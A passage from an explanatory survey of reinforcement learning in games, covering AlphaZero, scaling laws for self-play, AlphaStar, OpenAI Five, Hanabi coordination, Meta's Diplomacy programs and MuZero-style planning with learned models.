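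The rematch answered the main objections, although the two programs still ran on different kinds of hardware, so it is hard to say exactly what equal conditions would be. AlphaZero's score of about 57% corresponds to a lead of roughly 50 Elo points, half its lead in the first match. Chess programs had been far better than people for years, so the most important result was that a program with only the rules and its own games played at least as well as Stockfish, which contained decades of human work on evaluating positions and deciding which lines to skip.

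### Why self-play works in these games

Self-play gives a program an equally strong opponent at every stage of training. A beginner who plays only against grandmasters loses every game, so the results contain almost no information about which moves were better. When two copies of a program play each other, fairly small differences in move quality can decide the result. The opponent improves along with the program, so nobody has to arrange a series of stronger opponents.

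The rules also determine the winner with certainty, so the program can't raise its reward by persuading a judge or finding a mistake in a scoring formula. The training target z is correct even when the network is still very poor at the game.

A further reason comes from the mathematics of two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. If the players swap colours so that neither has an advantage, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy averages at least zero against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time. Even an opponent who knows this strategy can't expect to win more often than they lose.

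Because of this property, a program can train without information about its future opponents. If it finds an equilibrium strategy by playing itself, that strategy also holds up against people, even without training on human games. If its current strategy is not an equilibrium, some other strategy beats it, and the program may find that strategy through self-play and learn from it.

The guarantee applies only to the equilibrium itself, which a trained network only approximates. People later found ways to beat Go programs that were far stronger than any human in normal play. Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies, like a player who answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, and this became a serious problem in StarCraft. With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium strategy loses the guarantee, because the other players can together harm the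 one using it. Silver and colleagues accordingly describe their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which both players can see everything.

### What DeepMind supplied

AlphaZero's only explicit knowledge of chess was the rules, but the rules of a board game provide an unusual amount of help:

- The program knew exactly which moves were legal, what position each would lead to and when the game was over. It never had to learn how its actions affected the board.
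- The rules also served as a fast and perfect simulator. If AlphaGo Zero's training games lasted 200 moves on average, 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move add up to about 1.6 trillion simulations. No mistake in any of them had a cost.
- The program could start again as often as it liked. Each game began from the same position, and the search could return to the current position 1,600 times before committing to a move.
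- Every game had a clear result, which the computer worked out without human judgement.

DeepMind also made some smaller choices based on the games. The network's input had the shape of the board, and games that ran too long ended automatically. For Go, DeepMind used a precise version of the scoring rules, because the usual ones don't give a definite score if the players stop before the boundaries are settled. It also tuned the search settings to Go for AlphaGo Zero, but not for AlphaZero.

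These items are fairly easy to replace for another board game but very hard to replace for most other work. A company negotiating a contract has no exact rules for how the other side will respond, and it can't restart the same negotiation 1,600 times.

### How strength grows with compute

The third premise of the argument from the lineage was that strength rises with compute. DeepMind's results were consistent with this, but the company trained only a few very large systems. Two later projects measured how strength varied with compute by training many small ones.

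Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player places pieces on a diamond-shaped board to try to connect their own two opposite sides. Hex is convenient for such a study because the board can be any size. Jones used boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on these boards, so he could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

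The best networks gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute until they reached perfect play. At that rate, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two thirds of the time. Performance showed no sudden jumps that might have indicated a key insight. Jones also found that a network with ten times as much training compute could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search during play.

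The compute needed for perfect play at Hex rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. A 9 by 9 board therefore needed over 100,000 times as much compute as a 3 by 3 board. The increase was regular enough that Jones could use results on small boards to predict results on larger ones, but he warned that this regularity might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They expressed the relationship as a power law. If two players train with compute C₁ and C₂, each with a network of the best size for its budget, the expected score of the first player is:

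E = 1 / (1 + (C₂ / C₁)^α)

The exponent α determines how much a player gains from extra compute. In both games it was about 0.55, so a player with ten times its opponent's compute should score about 78%. Jones's results for Hex correspond to an exponent of about 1.3, which would raise that score to about 95%. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested that it might come from the games or the network design.

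Strength also followed a power law in the number of weights, with exponents of 0.88 and 0.87, if the networks trained for long enough. In Connect Four, larger networks brought no further improvement once they came within about ten Elo points of a perfect player, because there was nothing left to learn.

Together, the two laws show how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and longer training. By this calculation, DeepMind's networks may have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. This is a long extrapolation from small networks of a simpler type playing much easier games, and Neumann and Gros say the law might not hold for Go, chess or shogi. Smaller networks also have the advantage of running faster during play.

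### When larger networks play worse

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, later trained networks on checkers and on Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds from a row of pits. Strength first rose with network size, as before, but fell beyond a certain size, and the largest networks played worse than some smaller ones. Oware networks trained with different settings became stronger still, so the original Oware networks had not reached perfect play.

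The likely explanation is how often different positions come up in training. In Connect Four, early positions are the most common because every game starts the same way and then diverges. Checkers and Oware games also diverge, but they converge again as pieces leave the board, so many games end in the same few positions. In Oware, the larger networks predicted results better from these late positions and worse from early ones.

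Learning late positions at the expense of early ones is a bad exchange, because late positions have so few possible continuations that even a simple search can find the right move, while the opening requires judgement. The largest Oware network had learned the early positions quite well, then partly forgot them towards the end of training. Neumann and Gros suggest that this may happen because the estimated value of an early position keeps changing as the players improve, while the value of a late position is almost fixed. They note that simply removing the late positions from training does not solve the problem.

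Go and chess games usually end in many different positions, so they may avoid this failure. The networks in these experiments were also small. But the results show that strength doesn't always increase with network size in self-play, even when the rules are simple and the simulator is perfect.

### What a power law in one game implies

A power law measured in one game is useful for forecasting performance in that game. Researchers can train a few small networks and estimate how well a larger one will play, as long as the method stays the same and the players are not yet close to perfect. Jones extends such forecasts to larger boards, which are harder versions of the same problem.

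The extra compute doesn't necessarily make a network better at anything other than the game it trains on. Neumann and Gros found nearly the same exponents for Connect Four and Pentago, but they trained separate networks for each game. Their result shows that the networks improve with compute at similar rates, which isn't evidence that practice at one game helps with the other.

Elo points are a poor measure of general ability because they only describe how often one player beats another. DeepMind included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when it rated the versions of AlphaGo, because ratings based only on games between the programs came out unrealistically high. Such ratings don't show how many points a scientific discovery would require, or whether a task has a level of perfect play at which progress stops.

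Performance can improve predictably with compute even when the compute that harder tasks require grows much faster than the compute available. If the compute needed for perfect play in Hex kept rising sevenfold with each one-step increase in board width beyond the boards that Jones tested, a 19 by 19 board would need about 280 million times as much as a 9 by 9 board. Superhuman play doesn't require perfect play, so it may still be feasible on large boards.

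These measurements all come from settings where compute can produce as much correct experience as the program needs. With ten times as many chips, a company can generate ten times as many games of Hex in a day. A robot that learns by handling real objects doesn't benefit in the same way, because each attempt takes as long as before.

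## StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy, 2019–2022

In chess, Go and Hex, two players take turns and both can see the whole board. StarCraft II and Dota 2 are real-time video games in which each side sees only the parts of the map near its own units. Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who can rarely win without help from each other. Between 2019 and 2022, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta built strong programs for these games, and all three used some of the human knowledge that AlphaZero had done without.

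AlphaZero's tree search is hard to apply to games like StarCraft. It starts from a known position, but a StarCraft player doesn't know what the opponent has built. It also assumes that players take turns. When they move at the same time, a predictable player is easy to beat, so the best policy may be partly random. StarCraft also has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with around 250 legal moves per turn in Go. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, and OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, both take each action directly from a network's output, without a tree search.

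### How self-play goes in circles

Rock-paper-scissors shows what can go wrong when a program trains only against the latest version of itself. In this example, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the program starts out playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

1. Against a copy of itself, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game on average, rock earns 0 and scissors −0.25. Training makes paper more likely.
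2. Once the program plays mostly paper, scissors earns the most, so training shifts it towards scissors.
3. Once it plays mostly scissors, rock earns the most, and the program returns to where it began.

The program remains as easy to beat as it was at the start, although its results look like steady progress because each new version beats the previous one.

Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against an even mixture of all earlier versions. If one earlier version plays rock and one plays paper, the best response is paper. Once the mixture contains one rock and three papers, the best response is scissors. Over time the mixture approaches the equilibrium of one third rock, one third paper and one third scissors. The mixture converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

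StarCraft has similar cycles. An early attack beats a player who has spent everything on the economy, a solid defence beats the early attack, and a player who invests in the economy outgrows one who spent heavily on defence.

### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies of up to hundreds of units. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units and need different strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people. The network learned to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. DeepMind then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Imitation alone produced a program that ranked above 84% of human players.

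Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. DeepMind still used the human games at this stage. It penalised AlphaStar for moving too far from the network trained to imitate humans, and in some games gave it extra reward for following a build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) taken from a human game. Without this help, a program that had learned to fight with ground units would hardly ever learn to use air units, because its first clumsy attempts would lose games and training would discourage them before it improved.

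To prevent cycles, DeepMind trained twelve agents together in a league and regularly saved frozen copies of them as further opponents. The agents had different roles:

- Main agents, one for each race, were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all past players in the league. The remaining 15% were against old versions they could no longer beat and past exploiters.
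- Main exploiters, also one for each race, trained only to beat the main agents. Once one of them had won more than 70% of its games against all three, or had run out of time, DeepMind saved a copy and reset the agent to the imitating network.
- League exploiters, two for each race, trained against all past players to find strategies that no one in the league could beat.

An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. A surprise attack that fails against any prepared opponent is still useful if it beats a main agent, because the main agent then trains against it.

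The league also concentrated on difficult opponents. For past players, the probability of choosing opponent B was proportional to:

(1 − chance of beating B)^p

The exponent p sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose p is 2 and a main agent beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games against them. If it chose among the three evenly, it would play a third of the games against the player it beats 90% of the time.

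DeepMind tested these choices in smaller experiments with one map and one race. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also trained against past players. But the plain self-play agent was much more prone to forgetting how to beat its past versions. Its win rate against its hardest past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the agent trained with both methods. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

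Earlier StarCraft programs often relied on superhuman speed, sometimes taking tens of thousands of actions per minute. Vinyals and colleagues limited AlphaStar to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds and made it move a camera around the map, as people do. It also had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between receiving a frame and acting on it. AlphaStar kept some advantages, such as selecting units anywhere on the map, but a professional player approved the conditions. In the small experiments, doubling the action limit lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,411, possibly because the agent then spent its training on quick manoeuvres instead of varied strategies.

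The final version of AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, and won 61 of 90 games. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Its ratings would place it below about 60 of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server when it played Protoss, its best race, and below about 220 when it played Zerg, its weakest. AlphaStar was therefore elite but not superhuman. The test didn't show how well it would perform against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

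### What the human replays contributed

DeepMind also measured the effect of removing the human data. The ratings below come from the same small experiments and use a scale on which a program that does nothing scores 0.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
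| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |
| StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| StarCraft's built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the game's "very easy" opponent. Starting from human play made a large difference, but RL then added only 84 points over imitation alone. Most of the gain from RL came when human data continued to guide the agent throughout training. This is good evidence for the weak thesis in one game, since the same network became much stronger with RL than without it.

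The StarCraft experiments are weaker evidence against the strong thesis because they were much shorter than the full training run and tested only one way of learning without human data. Two-player StarCraft is also zero-sum, so self-play could in principle find an equilibrium with enough compute. The experiments do show that a method that works in Go can fail badly at a practical scale when good strategies are hard to find by chance.

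### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and each player controls a character called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program trained without human games. Copies of one network controlled the five heroes on a team. Because the players on a team share everything they see, the game is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game.

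OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares the reward that followed an action with the reward the network had predicted. PPO makes the action more likely if the result was better than predicted, and less likely if it was worse. It also limits the size of each change, because a large change based on a few lucky games can ruin a good policy. With a limit of 20%, for example, PPO stops pushing an action's probability up once it has risen from 0.10 to above 0.12 in that round of training.

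A typical game of Dota 2 lasts 45 minutes and has about 20,000 steps, so a reward for winning alone would be extremely sparse. OpenAI's researchers used their knowledge of the game to add rewards for events such as collecting resources and penalties for others such as losing a hero. They then subtracted the other team's reward, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss. To keep the program from forgetting how to beat older strategies, they had it play 20% of its games against earlier versions and the rest against the current one.

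The discount factor, γ, also had to suit such long games. With a step of 0.133 seconds and γ = 0.9993, the program took account of rewards over roughly the next three minutes. It won more often when OpenAI raised γ to extend this period to between 6 and 12 minutes.

OpenAI trained its Dota program for 180 days over a ten-month period, using about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a full day. OpenAI changed the network more than twenty times to keep up with new versions of the game and changes to its own code, each time carrying over what the network had learned. It then trained a second program from scratch using only the final set-up. This took two months and about a fifth of the compute, and the new program beat the old one in over 98% of games. The original result was therefore repeatable, and much of the original compute had gone into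 developing the method.

The program played a restricted version of Dota 2. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules set the order in which the program bought items and learned abilities. It received the state of the game as lists of numbers instead of pixels, so it took in everything at once, while people had to click around the map to see it. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly shorter than the 250 typical of people.

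On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that the human side abandoned. It won about 99% of the games played to the end.

The program lost 42 games to 29 teams, so 13 of the losses were to teams that had already beaten it. Some of these teams may have found a weakness they could use again, but strong teams could also have won twice without one. An earlier version did have an obvious weakness. It depended on large group fights early in the game, and if opponents avoided them, it fell behind and couldn't recover.

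OpenAI Five is better evidence than AlphaStar for superhuman play without human games. But OpenAI used a hand-made reward and scripts instead of recorded games, so human knowledge still entered the training. The win over OG is also evidence only for the version of Dota 2 with 17 heroes.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had to beat their opponents. A program that has to cooperate with people faces a different problem, which is easiest to see in Hanabi, a card game in which players work together to build five stacks of cards in order, one for each colour. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints about colour or rank, and each hint uses one of a limited supply of tokens.

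Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey extra information. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), two copies of a program might learn that the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card". This convention works very well when both players know it, but a new partner who doesn't will conclude only that some of their cards are blue.

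Self-play doesn't discourage private conventions, because an agent's partner always shares them. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, by Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), found that agents trained with an extension of DQN cooperated badly with simple rule-based programs they had not trained with. Agents trained with those programs instead did poorly with copies of themselves. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), 30 self-play runs on a tiny version of Hanabi settled on different conventions, and players from runs with different conventions misunderstood each other.

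One remedy is to prevent agents from learning arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses the fact that swapping the colours of all the cards leaves the game unchanged. In each training game, one partner sees the colours randomly swapped. A rule that gives "blue" a special meaning then fails, because the partner may see those cards as red. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained this way tend to use rank hints to mean that a card is safe to play.

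A game with levers shows why this can help. Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1, and one pays 0.9. A pair that trains together can settle on any lever that pays 1. Strangers who each pick one of those nine at random match a ninth of the time and earn about 0.11 on average. They do much better if both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

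This works if the partner reasons the same way, but people often have conventions already. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that agents trained to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners who use them. Such an agent needs information about its partner, so *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) recommended showing an agent ten games by its new teammates before testing it with them. Research on the problem continues, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses Hanabi to test agents built on language models.

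### DORA

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. All players write down orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the simpler no-press version, players can communicate only through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, a program trained without human data or hand-made extra rewards. Each turn, DORA considers a set of promising orders for every player, estimates the value of the resulting positions and calculates an approximate equilibrium among these orders. Its networks then learn from the result, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its search.

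Meta first tested DORA on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It won 87% of 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. This is strong evidence that self-play can handle a huge number of possible actions without human help. DORA's strategy was still far from a perfect equilibrium, since a program trained to beat it won more than 85% of the time.

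The seven-player version gave a very different result. Meta placed one copy of a program among six copies of another, so a program as strong as its opponents should score about 14.3%. One of the opponents, SearchBot, had learned from human games.

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
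| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Program that began with human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program that began with human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did terribly among copies of DORA, but DORA did slightly worse than average among copies of SearchBot. If DORA were simply the stronger player, it should have done well in both settings. The two runs of DORA were also incompatible with each other, although they differed only in their random starting points.

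This is probably because each group had its own conventions. Suppose two allies want to capture a province, and it doesn't matter which one attacks and which supports. If everyone in a group expects the northern player to attack, that convention is stable, but so is the opposite one. A newcomer with the wrong expectation orders support for an attack that never comes. The newcomer may have played well in its own group, and more training there would not reveal the mistake.

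### Diplodocus and Cicero

Meta's next program, Diplodocus, used human games to stay close to human conventions while RL improved its play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give each player in the search the following goal:

expected score − λ × distance from human play

The distance is a standard measure of how far the player's probabilities differ from those of a network that imitates people. A large λ keeps play close to the human pattern, and a small λ allows more freedom to pursue a higher score. In the simplest version, the search ends up giving each action a probability proportional to:

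human probability × e^(expected score / λ)

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, and the expected scores are 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B. With λ = 0.1, the search chooses B about 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it almost always chooses B. Diplodocus models the other players as having a range of λ values, some of them high, but generally uses a very low one itself. It therefore predicts that its opponents will play roughly like people and searches for a strong response.

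Meta tested the programs in 200 games, each with one program and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. Diplodocus clearly outscored DORA, but the margin of error for each version was about four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that it was better than the best people.

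Starting from human data was not enough to keep a program compatible with people. When Meta continued self-play without the penalty for departing from human play, a program that had begun by imitating people drifted away from their style. In games among a varied group of programs, it scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. AlphaStar had also gained far more from human data used to guide it throughout training than from human data used only as a starting point.

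Cicero extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate privately in writing. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues started with a language model pretrained on internet text and trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games. A planning system uses the board and the conversation to predict what the other players will do, and chooses moves for Cicero and its partner. The language model then writes a message consistent with those moves, and filters remove many messages that make no sense or would harm Cicero's position.

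In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told during the games that they were facing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably helped to hide Cicero's occasional contradictions. Cicero modeled only how a conversation would affect the current turn, so it could not plan to build trust over a whole game. It reached the level of strong human players, and needed human data for both its language and its strategy.

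### Human data as a shortcut and as a requirement

Human data solved two different problems in these systems. In StarCraft, it helped the program find strategies that random exploration would almost never reach. Though very valuable, it was only a shortcut, because the game's rules determine which strategies win. OpenAI Five used a hand-made reward instead of human data, and DORA mastered two-player Diplomacy without either.

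When a program has to cooperate with people, human data provides information that isn't in the rules. Diplomacy's rules don't determine that players should write in English or which ally should attack. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply to Diplomacy, and Bakhtin and colleagues argue in the Diplodocus paper that self-play alone may therefore do badly with people even with infinite compute. Self-play from scratch still produced superhuman results in six-player poker, perhaps because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

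This is a more serious objection to the strong thesis than AlphaStar's poor result without human data, because more compute doesn't remove it. Many valuable tasks, such as teaching or managing a team, depend on what other people expect. A program starting from random weights could learn these expectations by dealing with people directly, but only at human speed. Cicero's 40 games took 72 hours. At that rate, the 125,261 games in the collection Meta used to build Cicero would take about 26 years to play one after another. Playing many games at once would take less time, but each game would still need six people.

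## Planning with a learned model, 2019–2026

In November 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the exact simulator with a learned model. Later programs used learned models to greatly reduce the practice they needed, and one learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training.

### How MuZero plans

MuZero combines three functions, which DeepMind trained together:

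- The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands for the current situation: s = h(observations). In Atari, the observations are the last 32 frames and the actions that went with them.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: (r, s′) = g(s, a).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position: (p, v) = f(s).

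Before each move, the program encodes the current situation once with h. It then runs a search much like AlphaZero's, but each new position in the tree is a hidden state from g instead of a board that follows from the rules. In Atari, rewards can arrive along the way, so the value of a path combines the predicted rewards with the value predicted at its end. For a path of two actions, this is:

value of path = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²v

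If the predicted rewards are 0 and 1, the final value is 5 and γ is 0.997, the path is worth 0 + 0.997 + 0.994 × 5 = 5.97.

AlphaZero's selection formula adds a bonus to the average value of rarely tried moves. This works when values stay between fixed limits, but some Atari scores run into the hundreds of thousands and would make the bonus negligible. MuZero therefore rescales values using the lowest and highest found in the current search. If these are 2 and 10, a value of 6 becomes 0.5.

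### How it learns the model

MuZero trains on its own recorded games. Starting from a real observation, the training procedure applies the dynamics function five times, each time with the action the program actually took. It compares the predictions at the start and after each step with the record:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c × ‖θ‖²

The sum covers the starting point and the five steps, and the last term is the same penalty on large weights as in AlphaGo Zero. The reward target is the reward the program received. The policy target is each action's share of the search's visits. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them.

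Suppose that in Breakout the third action makes the ball break a brick, which scores a point. The dynamics function g predicts that point from the third action and the hidden state after two applications of g. This hidden state must contain enough information to predict the point, and training uses the prediction error to adjust both g and h. The loss doesn't compare the hidden state with the next real screen, so the model can lose a background colour that never affects the score.

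### MuZero's results

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, using a somewhat smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero's search in Go kept pace with AlphaZero's, which used the exact rules, at thinking times of up to 10 seconds per move. MuZero had trained with about 0.1 seconds per move, so its learned model of Go must have been accurate enough for searches a hundred times longer than those in training.

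On Atari, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game and reached a median of 2,041% of the human tester's score. It beat R2D2, the best earlier program, which had no model, on 42 of the 57 games. A version trained on 200 million frames per game reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier program given a similar amount of experience. This version learned more from old experience by repeating the searches with its newest network.

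The learned model seems to have helped MuZero play Atari games mainly by improving its training. After training, MuZero still played well when it chose actions with a single simulation, which amounts to using the policy network alone. But when the researchers replaced its training objective with Q-learning in Ms. Pac-Man, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. A model that learns rewards from experience can't point the search towards a key that the program has never reached, so planning alone doesn't solve sparse rewards.

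### What "without the rules" means

The claim that MuZero plays without knowing the rules is accurate for its lookahead search. Unlike AlphaZero's search, this search can consider an illegal move or continue past checkmate. In practice, the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games, and it is trained to keep predicting the same result after a game ends.

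Outside the search, DeepMind still supplied the rules. In every training game, a simulator updated the board after each real move, listed the legal moves, ended the game and reported the result. MuZero could play only the listed moves. DeepMind also used its knowledge of chess to design the input. It gave the network the last 100 positions instead of AlphaZero's eight, because whether a game is drawn can depend on what happened many moves earlier.

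A person who wants MuZero to learn a new board game still has to program the game's rules. But MuZero needs that simulator only for the moves it actually plays, not for the 800 simulations before each move, which use its learned model. This hardly matters in chess, where simulating a move takes little compute, but it would matter for a robot, which can't rewind the physical world to try other actions.

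### Video compression

In 2022 DeepMind and Google applied MuZero to a practical task, video compression. Compression software has to decide how much detail to keep in each frame while keeping the whole file under a size limit. If it uses too much data on a quiet opening, too little is left for an action scene at the end. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, had MuZero make this decision by choosing a number from 0 to 255 for every frame.

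The task had no win or loss, so the researchers defined one by comparing the program's result on each video with a running average of its earlier results on that video. If both the new file and the earlier average met the size limit, the program received +1 for better picture quality than its average and −1 for worse. Otherwise the reward depended on whether it had reduced the excess size. As in self-play, the standard rose as the program improved.

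The researchers trained MuZero on 20,000 short videos and tested it on 3,062 clips from a separate collection. It needed 4.72% less data than the standard method in libvpx, a widely used compression program, for the same picture quality. A version whose reward also accounted for file size saved 6.28%. The savings were only 0.53% and 1.88% when quality was measured by VMAF, which estimates how good the picture looks to people. MuZero exceeded the size limit in about 20% of cases, compared with 64% for libvpx.

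This is a real gain outside games, and it carried over to new videos. But the task resembles a game, since the compression software served as a simulator and a computer could calculate the score. The result is also limited evidence about planning, because the program had to predict additional measurements of the video before it learned a usable model, and the final version chose its numbers without search to save time.

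### How far the learned model can be trusted

MuZero learns from the situations its own policy produces. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether its model is also accurate for other policies. They trained 80 agents in three simple environments (Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout) and compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total those actions earned.

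The model was very accurate one or two steps ahead, but its errors grew with each further step, even under the agent's own policy. The errors were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agent developed later. This limits planning, because a search can't discover a better policy if the model underestimates its value.

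The researchers then removed the policy network's guidance and let the search consider all actions equally. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result depended on the model alone. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent but much less well than one using the true simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When the researchers restored the policy network, planning beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. They conclude that the policy network both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

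These were small environments, and MuZero's long searches in Go suggest that its model can be much more accurate than it was in them. But the finding is still a reason for caution about reusing such a model for new tasks, which usually require actions that the old policy rarely took. The model's errors are largest for those actions.

A second obstacle is that the model may have discarded information the new task needs. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward only for speed, and two routes take equally long, but one passes a charging station. A model that predicts rewards perfectly can treat the routes as identical. If the robot later has to save its battery, planning with that model will not show which route is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states more generally that a model can be sufficient for a restricted set of policies and values without being an adequate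 model of the environment.

### EfficientZero

AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go. A professional who plays five games a day would need about 11,500 years to play that many. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses this comparison to introduce EfficientZero, a version of MuZero designed to learn each Atari game from two hours of play, about as much practice as the human testers had.

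EfficientZero makes three changes:

- It trains the predicted hidden state to match the one that the representation function computes from the next real screen. This provides hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, where the reward is only one.
- It predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball but hard to say in exactly which frame the point will be lost.
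- It corrects old experience. Rewards that followed from an outdated policy are a poor guide to the current one, so the program uses fewer of them and runs a fresh search from the point where it stops.

The researchers tested each change by leaving it out. The scores are averages over 26 Atari games on the scale where the human tester has 100%:

| Program | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |
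| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without matching hidden states | 88% | 34% |
| Without total rewards | 148% | 55% |
| Without correcting old experience | 147% | 84% |

Matching the hidden states helped most. Another network, trained to redraw the screen from the model's predicted hidden states, could produce recognisable images only if the model had this extra training. MuZero's standard loss had not preserved enough information to redraw the screen.

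On the same 26 games, DQN had reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 500 times as much data. EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 games, but in Private Eye it scored 97 points to the tester's 69,571. These results show that RL from scratch doesn't always need years of experience, at least where rewards are frequent. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) continued this work on tasks with both discrete and continuous actions.

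### DreamerV3

DreamerV3 trains its policy inside the learned model, on imagined sequences of 16 steps. The policy then acts directly in the real environment, without searching first. A second network estimates the value of what comes after the 16 steps. The model also has to reconstruct what the agent observes, so it keeps information that has no known connection to the reward.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, applied DreamerV3 to more than 150 tasks in eight domains without changing its settings. *Nature* published the work in 2025. The tasks included Atari, simulated robots, 3D mazes and games with randomly generated levels. One difficulty was that rewards differ enormously in size between tasks. DQN had reduced every gain to +1. DreamerV3 compresses rewards instead:

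symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

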